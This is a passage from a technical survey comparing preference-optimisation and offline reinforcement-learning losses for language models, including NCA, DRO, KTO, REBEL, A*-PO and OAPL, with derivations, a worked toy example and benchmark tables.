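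| ASDiv (word problems) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA has a higher average than DPO for both models, but 86% of the smaller model's gain under NCA comes from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of simple word problems. On the other six benchmarks, NCA raised the smaller model's average only from 22.3% to 24.3%, while DPO lowered it to 20.7%. NCA raised the larger model's average by 1.6 points, and most of its lead over DPO there is due to DPO lowering the average.

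The two models also had different starting points. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the larger one on UltraInteract's preferred responses, but started the smaller one from a general chat model. NCA raises the likelihood of preferred responses, so some of the smaller model's gain may come just from imitating correct solutions. The comparison doesn't include a version of that model fine-tuned only on the preferred responses, which would have shown how much.

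Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA does better on reasoning because it keeps the preferred responses likely. Good solutions are rare in mathematics, and the preferred response is often a correct one, so making it less likely should hurt performance. Their curves show the likelihood of preferred responses falling under DPO and rising under NCA. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two losses also differ in how far they push the scores and when they stop. The same pattern appeared on UltraFeedback, but InfoNCA still scored slightly higher than NCA there with GPT-4 as the judge.

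When Chen and colleagues varied the constants on UltraFeedback, with γ from 0.0003 to 1, DPO's performance collapsed at some settings and suffered when the policy moved far from its starting point. NCA's performance held up better in both cases. On UltraInteract they used only γ = 0.1, so an unsuitable setting may explain some of DPO's poor performance there.

Adding a supervised term for the preferred response to the DPO loss would test the explanation more directly. Pang and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2024, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) analyses it. A large enough coefficient on this term stops the preferred response from losing probability, but it also tends to pull the policy away from the reference, which makes the coefficient hard to choose. NCA has a built-in limit, because its downward term grows as the preferred response's score rises.

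### Classifying the model's own responses: SPACE

The same kind of classifier also works without rewards. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 prompts, each with a high-quality demonstration. In each round, the previous round's policy writes a response to every prompt. These responses serve as the noise, and training teaches the new policy to tell the demonstrations from them.

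Neither gap in NCA's guarantee arises in this setting. The demonstrations are real samples from the target distribution, so there is no Z(x) to estimate, and the score is the plain log-ratio. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the policy matches the demonstration distribution, and that further rounds then leave the policy unchanged.

They compare SPACE with SPIN, an earlier method that trains on the gap between the two scores, much as DPO does. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 48.4%:

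| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |

In the first round, the demonstrations' scores rose under SPACE and fell under SPIN, even though SPIN widened the gap. Imitation alone probably doesn't explain SPACE's lead, since supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 demonstrations did worse than SPACE with 50,000.

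SPIN's instability seems better explained by the shared fall in scores, which its loss does not prevent, than by the cause Wang and colleagues give. They attribute it to the loss becoming constant when the model's response is the same as the demonstration. The loss is constant for identical pairs, but not for two independent samples from the same distribution. Each sample is then equally likely to be the demonstration, so a logistic loss on the gap is lowest when all the scores are equal, which favors leaving the policy unchanged.

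### Repairing DPO instead of replacing it

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a missing part of the DPO loss. Averaged over all possible pairs, the loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. One raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers that of the rest. The other is a regulariser that depends on the gaps between scores but not on which response won. If the regulariser covers every possible response, it determines the absolute level of the scores. Ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, so adding the same amount to both responses' scores doesn't change the loss.

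Their method, proximalised preference optimisation (PRO), lumps all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response". It has nearly all the probability under both policies, so its log-ratio is almost zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero. For a preference pair with their default settings, the loss is

L = −log σ(s_w − s_l) − ½ Σ [ log σ(s) + log σ(−s) ],

where the sum covers the winner and the loser. The added terms pull each score towards zero. If the two scores can vary freely, the minimum is at about 0.76 for the winner and −0.76 for the loser. PRO therefore limits how far a bad response can fall, which pairwise NCA doesn't.

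PRO also accepts yes-or-no labels and graded scores, replacing each response's win rate with its reward minus the average reward. With graded scores, its optimum is generally not the usual target policy. The loss may have no minimum unless the regulariser's coefficient is large enough, because the loss can otherwise keep falling as a bad response's probability approaches zero. In a test with 99% of the desirable responses removed, raising the coefficient from 2.5 to 17.5 raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 5.6% to 57.2%.

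Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback pairs and reported each method's best result over several values of γ:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval, instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |

NCA beats DPO on two of the three benchmarks. PRO beats both methods on all three, though its lead over NCA on MT-Bench is negligible. With graded scores, going from two responses per prompt to four raised NCA's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 43.5% to 45.8%, and PRO's from 45.9% to 49.5%.

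### When likelihood and quality come apart

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on whether NCA works because it keeps good responses likely. Vu, Zhao and Wang trained two models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. The preferred response was expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger model, and the rejected response was the model's own attempt. They measured how training changed the log-probability per token of the expert speech, and how many words a speech recogniser got wrong in newly generated speech.

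| Model and expert | Loss | γ | Change in expert log-probability | Word error rate (%) | Before training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | 4.59 | 3.87 |
| CosyVoice, recordings | NCA | 0.1 | +0.033 | 3.76 | 3.87 |
| CosyVoice, recordings | DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | 29.78 | 3.87 |
| CosyVoice, recordings | NCA | 0.01 | +0.061 | 3.67 | 3.87 |
| CosyVoice, stronger model | DPO | 0.1 | −0.318 | 3.27 | 3.87 |
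| CosyVoice, stronger model | NCA | 0.1 | +0.038 | 3.62 | 3.87 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | DPO | 0.1 | −0.685 | 18.12 | 9.50 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | NCA | 0.1 | +0.018 | 9.71 | 9.50 |

The results for CosyVoice with human recordings show the same pattern as the UltraInteract experiment. DPO makes the expert speech less likely and the output worse, far worse at the smaller γ, while NCA avoids both problems. But with the stronger model as the expert, DPO lowers the expert speech's likelihood by almost as much and yet produces fewer errors than NCA. With GPT-SoVITS, NCA raises the likelihood, but the error rate goes up slightly.

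Vu and colleagues report most of these figures without confidence intervals, so the small differences may be noise. DPO's improvement with the stronger expert also appears on a second test set, where its error rate fell from 4.27% to 2.60%, compared with 3.24% for NCA. A fall in the likelihood of good responses is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the output is worse. NCA's tolerance of a poorly chosen γ has better support because it appears in both the chat and the speech experiments.

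## Regressing the log-ratio on the reward with a learned value

NCA's scores have to account for log Z(x), which in practice is estimated roughly from a few responses to the same prompt. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO; Richemond et al., 2024) instead trains a second network to predict the soft value V(x) = β log Z(x). It therefore needs only one scored response per prompt, such as a chatbot's answer that a user gave a thumbs up.

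### The squared loss

At the target policy, every response satisfies

r(x,y) − V(x) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

DRO squares the difference between the two sides and averages it:

L(π,V) = ½ E[ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )² ],

where E averages over prompts and over responses from the data distribution μ. This is least-squares regression, with V(x) plus β times the log-ratio as the prediction of the reward.

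With a squared loss, the best prediction for a response is its average reward, so DRO doesn't favour responses with noisy rewards, whereas exponential weights do. With thumbs-up data, the average reward is the share of users who approved.

### Why zero loss identifies the policy

The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the policy is π⋆ and the value is V. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other pair reaches zero, provided that the data distribution and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. Suppose a policy π and some function U(x) also have zero loss. The difference inside the square must then be zero for every response in the data, which means that

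π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(U(x)/β)

for every response the reference policy can write. Because π's probabilities add up to one, exp(U(x)/β) must equal Z(x). So U is the soft value and π is the target policy. Training can adjust the two networks independently, without enforcing the relation between them.

As with InfoNCA, the condition on the data matters. If the toy data contained only C and D, the loss at β = 1 could reach zero for any value above about 1.25, with the remaining probability on A and B.

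If a finite dataset has one response per prompt, the loss can reach zero even more simply, with the value network memorising each prompt's reward and the policy staying at π₀. Every difference is then zero, but the policy has learned nothing. The theorem rules this out only because it averages over all possible responses to each prompt. In practice, DRO relies on the value network to generalise from similar prompts to predict how well responses to a given prompt usually score.

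### What a wrong value does

Suppose V(x) is wrong and stays fixed while the policy trains. Richemond and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest loss then satisfies

β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − V(x) − ( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) ( V^π(x) − V(x) ),

where V^π(x), the average of r − β log(π/π₀) over the data, is the value that would fit π best. The last term is the distortion, and it depends on how the policy's probabilities compare with the data's.

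In the toy case at β = 1 the correct value is 1.55. Solving the equation for values 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low gives:

| Value used | Source of the responses | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (correct) | Any source that covers all four | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| 2.05 | Reference policy | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.223 | 0.614 |
| 2.05 | One copy of each | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.541 |
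| 1.05 | Reference policy | 0.129 | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.308 |
| 1.05 | One copy of each | 0.115 | 0.203 | 0.308 | 0.374 |
| 2.05 or 1.05 | Target policy | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |

If the value is 0.5 too high, the loss would be zero only if every response were exp(−0.5), or 0.61, times as likely as under the target policy. Those probabilities would add up to only 0.61, so some response has to end up above its zero-loss probability. Raising D adds least to the loss, because D holds a lot of probability but makes up little of the data. If the value is too low, the probabilities have to shrink to add up to one, and D loses most. If the responses come from the target policy itself, all of them are distorted equally, so the error has no effect.

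A real language model can move the missing probability to text outside the dataset. If the learned value is 0.5 too high and β = 1, the loss can be zero even though every training response is only 0.61 times as likely as it should be. The training responses still have the right odds relative to one another. The effect depends on the size of the error relative to β, so at β = 0.1 the same error makes the training responses exp(5), or about 150, times less likely than they should be.

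### The gradient, and why the value is not a baseline

Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's parameters gives

∇L = −β E[ ( r(x,y) − V(x) ) ∇ log π(y|x) − (β/2) ∇ ( log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )² ].

The first term raises the log-probability of responses whose reward exceeds the value and lowers that of the rest. The second term pulls every log-ratio back towards zero. All the log-ratios start at zero, so with the correct value the initial pushes on A, B, C and D are −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. They shrink as each log-ratio approaches its target. Unlike weighted likelihood, this loss directly lowers the log-probability of bad responses.

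The value network meanwhile moves towards V^π, which starts at the average reward in the data (1.0 for samples from the reference policy) and rises to 1.55 as the policy approaches the target. Richemond and colleagues divide the policy's gradient by β, which worked better in their experiments. Their printed algorithm omits the β that should then remain in front of the squared penalty, which is harmless at their default of β = 1 but wrong at any other setting.

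The term r − V looks like the advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning, where subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its average. The average stays the same because the samples come from the current policy. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over responses from π is the gradient of the sum of π's probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to one. A baseline that depends only on the prompt therefore adds nothing to the average gradient. When the responses come from another distribution, the average of ∇ log π(y|x) is generally not zero, so changing V changes where training ends.

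When the value is removed (V = 0) and the samples come from the reference policy, the toy policy settles at probabilities of 0.218, 0.284, 0.292 and 0.205. D gets less than half of its target probability, and the average reward is 1.48 instead of 2.08.

The squared penalty has a similar dependence on the data. The gradient of the KL divergence is

∇ KL(π‖π₀) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ∇ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

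For a single response, the gradient of half the squared log-ratio has the same form as the gradient of the KL penalty, but DRO averages it over the dataset instead of over the policy's own responses. The two averages are equal when the data is on-policy and generally differ otherwise. With offline data, the squared penalty therefore restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset, whereas KL would also penalize the policy for starting to produce responses that don't appear there.

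*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that with samples from the current policy and an accurate advantage, a squared loss of this kind has the same gradient as the KL-regularised objective, apart from the sign, so each small step improves the objective. It has no such guarantee for samples from any other policy, and adds importance weights for them. DRO does not use these weights. Its loss still has the right optimum if the data covers everything, but a step that lowers the loss can make the policy worse during training.

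### KTO, the earlier method for single responses

Before DRO, the main method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and respond less to each further gain or loss.

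KTO treats the log-ratio as the outcome and compares it with a reference point z₀. A response's value is

- λ_D σ( β ( log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − z₀ ) ) if it is desirable
- λ_U σ( β ( z₀ − log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ) ) if it is undesirable

and training maximises the average value. The constants λ_D and λ_U set the importance of each class, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. In theory z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Sampling from the policy to measure it would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Every example in the batch shares the resulting number, and no gradient passes through it.

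Richemond and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming the same Z(x) for every prompt in the batch, which they argue biases KTO towards worse policies. If a lenient grader scores every response to a second copy of the toy prompt four points higher, the two copies have soft values of 1.55 and 5.55, and no single constant fits both.

If the aim is the target policy, the objection is correct. But KTO has a different aim, which is to maximise a model of human utility. Suppose a share p of users approve of a response, and λ_D = λ_U = 1. Writing s for β times the log-ratio minus z₀, the average value is

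p σ(s) + (1 − p) σ(−s) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) σ(s).

This always rises with s if p is above one half and falls if p is below it. KTO therefore keeps pushing up both a response that 51% of users like and one that 99% like, although the push fades as s grows. With rewards of 0 and 1, DRO would settle at log-ratios for these two responses that differ by 0.48/β. KTO sorts responses into good and bad but doesn't estimate how good they are.

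Ethayarajh and colleagues see the fading push as an advantage because KTO nearly ignores examples that the policy strongly disagrees with, which may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that KTO can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. They also say that people's judgements of text almost certainly follow a different curve from their judgements of money, so the case for KTO rests mainly on its results.

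KTO performed well for its time. On models released in 2023 with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO, even though it was trained on the same preference pairs split into separate good and bad examples. With a Mistral-7B derivative trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 53.5% for KTO and 40.0% for DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one response from each pair, and 49.5% with both responses but no reference point. It has stayed in use; for example, *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

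### DRO's experiment

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using two T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. T5 dates from 2020, and both models had already gone through instruction tuning. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, judged which of two responses was more helpful, on five sets of 1,000 test prompts. The win rates were:

| Comparison | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
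| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations of the direct comparisons were 1.0 and 0.8 points, so DRO's lead is much larger than the noise, though it is smaller on the larger model. GPT-4 supplied the training scores and a different model judged the comparisons, which avoids one source of circularity that was present in the InfoNCA experiment.

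The comparison is not entirely fair, because DRO received more information than KTO. DRO used UltraFeedback's graded scores in full, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. KTO needs yes-or-no labels, so Richemond and colleagues called a response desirable if its reward was above the average of its batch. This discards the size of the difference and compares responses to different prompts. In the example with two copies of the toy prompt, the average reward is 3.5, so all four responses to the harshly graded prompt become undesirable, including D, and all four to the other become desirable, including A. DRO's value network can learn to correct for such differences between prompts, whereas KTO receives only the labels.

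The experiment also did not test DRO in the setting that motivated it, real user feedback with one binary label per prompt. The data had no thumbs-up labels, and the same prompt could appear several times with different responses, which makes the prompt's value easier to learn. Whether DRO beats KTO on real user feedback remains open.

Tuning raises a further doubt. On the smaller model, the win rates against the starting model depended on β as follows:

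| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

DRO did best at the default of 1, while KTO did best at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might have helped KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β between 0.01 and 0.5 for KTO, and report that it is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. Richemond and colleagues describe a search over β for KTO but none over its learning rate. DRO was fairly insensitive to its own two learning rates. When both were changed together over a fiftyfold range, its win rate stayed between 73.7% and 78.9%.

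The most informative test concerned the value network. Richemond and colleagues trained four versions of DRO for 10,000 steps, a quarter of the usual length, and measured the win rate against the starting model:

| | One value shared by the batch | A value for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value in one network | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |

With a value for each prompt, using separate networks for the policy and the value added 21 points, probably because fitting the value in a shared network changes parameters that also determine the text the policy generates. The best form of DRO therefore needs a second large network in memory during training, so it loses some of its simplicity advantage over online reinforcement learning.

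Using a value for each prompt mattered much less. With separate networks, it added 4.5 points over a single value for the whole batch. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming a single value, yet DRO with a single value still reached 72.1%, compared with KTO's best result of 67.5% after a full training run. Most of DRO's lead on the smaller model therefore probably comes from the graded scores, the squared loss or the tuning, and only a small part from its treatment of Z(x).

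### Learned values in later work

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work to a replication of DRO. Its method, OREO, also trains a policy and a separate value network on stored responses, but it applies the identity at every token. The value of a partly written response should equal the final reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios of the remaining tokens. If the value falls sharply after a wrong step, the policy's loss can penalize that step specifically. DRO has one residual for the whole response, so it pushes every token in the same direction.

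OREO's training data consisted of the model's own solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) for two models from 2024:

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
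| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| KTO | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.5% | 46.9% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% |

OREO has the best result in every column. A variant that applies the identity only once per response, which is DRO's policy loss plus a KL penalty, did worse than the token-level version. This suggests that on long reasoning tasks, much of the benefit of a learned value comes from locating mistakes within a response. Using the value network after training to guide a search over possible next steps also raised accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH by 17.9% relative to ordinary decoding.

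KTO's poor results in this table deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model using a tenth of DPO's learning rate for KTO, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times DPO's. KTO barely changed the model, as one would expect with such a low learning rate.

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same squared loss to larger models in online training. They derived it from generative flow networks, a family of methods for sampling objects in proportion to their reward. A small three-layer network predicts log Z(x) from the language model's internal representation of the prompt, and training uses eight fresh responses to each problem. On models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, they report an average improvement on mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO.

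FlowRL, however, changes the usual target. It divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, to keep long responses from dominating the loss, and multiplies the standardised rewards by 15. At zero loss, the log-ratios of two 1,000-token responses whose rewards differ by one standard deviation would differ by 15,000, which no realistic training run approaches. The diversity that Zhu and colleagues observe in the trained model's solutions is therefore hard to attribute to an exact match with a reward distribution.

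In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on FlowRL, found that FlowRL's learned normaliser contributed nothing. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy went from 35.61% to 36.19%. In FlowRL's training logs, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. They blame the mismatch between a policy that starts out well trained and a value network that starts from random parameters and has only a few hundred steps to learn. They instead estimate the normaliser by averaging over the responses sampled for each prompt, and have trained models of up to 235 billion parameters this way. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, also estimate each prompt's value by sampling, but do so before training, because a value function that generalises is hard to learn.

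The random-number result doesn't apply to DRO. FlowRL trains on nearly on-policy samples, where the value acts much like an ordinary baseline, so an error in the value adds noise to the gradient but hardly changes the gradient's average. DRO trains on a fixed dataset, where the same error changes the solution, as the toy case shows. A learned value matters most when the data is offline and each prompt has a single response, but it is also hardest to learn there because the data provides the least information about it.

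## Estimating, cancelling or computing the normalising constant

DRO learns the soft value V(x) of each prompt with a network, but there are other ways to handle this term. Two responses to the same prompt share the same V(x), so subtracting one response's equation from the other's cancels it. Several samples from the reference policy can provide an estimate of V(x). If the rewards can be transformed, a developer can also choose a transformation for which Z(x) has a known formula. Nearly all the methods below keep DRO's squared loss on the log-ratio, but they differ in how they handle the constant and what data they need to do so.

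### Cancelling the constant with a second response

At the target policy, any two responses y and y′ to a prompt satisfy

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = β [ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x) ) ].

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) squares the difference between the two sides and averages the result over pairs. DPO uses the same subtraction but keeps only which response won. In the toy case at β = 1, REBEL moves the log-ratios of D and C until they are 1 apart, and those of D and A until they are 3 apart. DPO on sorted pairs would keep widening both gaps.

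If the two responses to a prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, REBEL's subtraction can replace DRO's value network without changing which policy minimises the loss for that prompt. Let d be the reward minus β times the log-ratio. REBEL's loss then averages twice the variance of d, and DRO's loss with the best possible V(x) is half the variance of d.

However, REBEL needs two scored responses to every prompt, so it can't use most thumbs-up data. It also doesn't directly control the level of the log-ratios. Gao and colleagues show that zero loss implies a log-ratio of r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant must be −V(x)/β if the pairs cover every possible response, because probabilities sum to one. But if the data contains only C and D, both can become much less likely together, as under InfoNCA.

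A single pair can also push a response's probability in the wrong direction. At the first step, the pair D and C pushes D up and C down equally, although the target policy raises C's probability from 0.2 to 0.314. With random pairs from the reference policy, these errors average out, and C gains overall because the responses paired with it have an average reward of 1.0. Pairing only the best response with the worst gives no such correction, because B and C never appear.

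In each round of the original algorithm, the current policy generates new responses and replaces π₀ in the loss. The tilt therefore compounds across rounds, as in repeated exponential weighting, and only the first round fits the usual target policy.

Gao and colleagues prove that if the average squared error of the regression is at most ε in each of T rounds, then at least one of the policies falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε). Here C is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability of a response and the data's. For data from the toy reference policy, C is 10 if the comparison policy always writes D. For long text, C can be extremely large unless the data contains the kind of response the comparison policy would write.

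In the main experiment, Pythia models from 2023 learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| DPO on a fixed preference dataset | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
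| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

The comparison with DPO on fresh pairs is the most informative because both methods generated pairs from the current policy and scored them with the same reward model, but DPO used only the sign of the reward difference. REBEL's lead of seven to eight points is large compared with standard deviations of about 1.4, although its policies also moved slightly further from the reference.

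REBEL's advantage over DPO was smaller in a later test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, where both methods trained on the best and worst of five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. After one round, REBEL led DPO by 48.3% to 44.9% on AlpacaEval 2 when scores were adjusted for length, but only by 41.8% to 41.6% when they weren't. On Arena-Hard, REBEL scored 34.5% and DPO 34.0%. Two more rounds of REBEL lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0%, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

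### Estimating the constant from reference samples

Since Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, the obvious estimate of the soft value from N samples is

V̂(x) = β log( (1/N) Σ exp(rᵢ/β) ).

This is called a log-mean-exp. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its algorithm, A*-PO, on it. Before training, A*-PO samples eight solutions to each mathematics problem from the reference policy and computes V̂(x) from their rewards of 0 or 1. This estimate then stays fixed. During training, A*-PO samples one solution per problem from the current policy and takes gradient steps on DRO's squared loss, with V̂(x) in place of the learned value.

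The estimate is feasible here because the reward has a maximum that the reference policy reaches fairly often. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the relative error of Z(x) estimated from N samples is at most √((1−p)/(pN)), however small β is. At p = 0.1, a hundred samples are enough for a rough estimate, but eight are too few because all eight fail 43% of the time, which makes V̂(x) zero. Taking the logarithm also biases V̂(x) downwards, though the bias shrinks as N grows.

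How much a run of failures matters depends on β. For p = 0.1, the true soft value is 0.25 at β = 0.5 but 0.998 at β = 0.001, where it is close to the reward of the best possible response. Brantley and colleagues therefore use two temperatures, 0.5 to compute V̂(x) and 0.001 in the loss. This makes the estimate smoother, but V̂(x) no longer estimates the soft value at the loss's temperature.

The mismatch does little harm in A*-PO because the solutions come from the current policy, which makes V̂(x) act much like an ordinary baseline computed in advance. A better baseline still helped in tests on a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose with N, levelling off at about N = 8, and also rose as the first temperature fell from infinity, where V̂(x) is the reference policy's average reward, to about 1/8. A lower temperature plausibly helps because it raises the baseline, which fits the policy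 better once the policy has improved.

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, after training on 7,500 competition problems. AMC 2023 has 40 competition questions, and accuracy on it is averaged over 32 attempts.

| | PPO | GRPO | REBEL | A*-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 20.5 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Peak memory (% of available) | 92.8 | 77.8 | 98.8 | 76.6 |
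| KL divergence from the reference | 0.133 | 0.172 | 0.124 | 0.078 |
| MATH500 (%) | 74.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Minerva Math (%) | 30.9 | 33.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| OlympiadBench (%) | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| AMC 2023 (%) | 55.5 | 55.9 | 56.9 | 56.3 |

A*-PO's advantage is speed. Its accuracy is about the same as REBEL's, and its 1.6-point lead on MATH500 is only eight problems. It uses almost as much memory as GRPO, which ran with only two responses per problem, a small group for that method. On longer reasoning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, A*-PO averaged 21.6% across four competitions, compared with 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. It trained in 49 hours, while PPO took 88 and GRPO took 90.

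The reference samples can also be used to filter problems, and dropping those on which all eight samples failed cut the time for the second stage by 28% with no loss of accuracy. Brantley and colleagues prove that the method approaches the target policy's average reward without any special exploration, provided that the reference policy has some minimum chance of solving every problem. The guarantee weakens as that minimum shrinks.

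### OAPL: the same estimate on stale data

Large training systems generate text with an inference engine, a separate program from the one that updates the weights. The two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights, and the engine often runs on an older copy. Most developers patch GRPO with importance weights to correct for this. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, instead make the engine's policy the reference policy in the squared loss. Their algorithm, OAPL, repeats four steps:

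1. Copy the trainer's weights to the inference engine.
2. Have the engine write a group of eight responses to each prompt, score them, and compute V̂(x) from the group's rewards.
3. Take L gradient steps on the squared loss, using the stored responses and the engine's own probabilities as π₀.
4. Delete the stored responses and start again.

Generation and training can run at the same time between copies. A*-PO, by contrast, keeps one reference policy throughout and trains on fresh responses.

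GRPO standardises the rewards in a group instead of computing V̂(x). It clips each token's probability ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, to stop the policy moving too far. Clipping removes the gradient only after a ratio has left that range, so it can't prevent a large first step or pull the policy back afterwards. OAPL's loss instead pulls the policy back towards the engine's policy, more strongly as the log-ratio grows.

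OAPL also uses two temperatures, 1 for V̂(x) and 0.001 in the loss, and here the mismatch changes which policy would minimise the loss. If two of eight responses are correct, V̂(x) is 0.357, and zero loss would require log-ratios of +643 for the correct responses and −357 for the others. With a temperature of 0.001 in both places, V̂(x) would be 0.9986 and the correct responses would need log-ratios of only +1.39, which makes them four times as likely. Ritter and colleagues justify the loss on the grounds that the target policy minimises it when V̂(x) is exact, but that argument doesn't cover these settings.

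In practice, OAPL raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to r − V̂(x), with a weak penalty that pulls it back towards the engine's policy. The penalty matters for long responses. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 100 and the penalty subtracts 0.1 from r − V̂(x), which is noticeable when rewards are 0 or 1.

On competition mathematics, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 2025 model, copying the weights every 50 steps. Their GRPO baseline used importance weights and responses at most one step old. OAPL was more accurate on all three sets of 2025 competition problems, with one, five or ten attempts per problem. Its outputs stayed varied, while GRPO's entropy collapsed. OAPL's training also remained stable with 100 steps between copies. Ritter and colleagues tried four combinations of temperatures for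 OAPL but describe no comparable search for GRPO, so the size of OAPL's lead is uncertain.

The coding experiment comes closer to training on a fixed dataset. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B generated eight programs for each problem in the training set of DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. OAPL dropped the problems with no correct program and trained on the rest for about 400 updates without generating new programs. The resulting model then generated a second dataset for 4,000 problems, and OAPL trained on that dataset for four passes.

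On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts tested. OAPL used about 200,000 generated programs in training, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or roughly 580,000 if its shorter ones count as half. But the reported OAPL model was the best of four checkpoints on the same benchmark, and Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that training works on stale data than that OAPL produces a better coding model.

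### Summing over the dataset

Both algorithms generate extra responses. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, try to estimate Z(x) from the scored responses already in the dataset. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), uses

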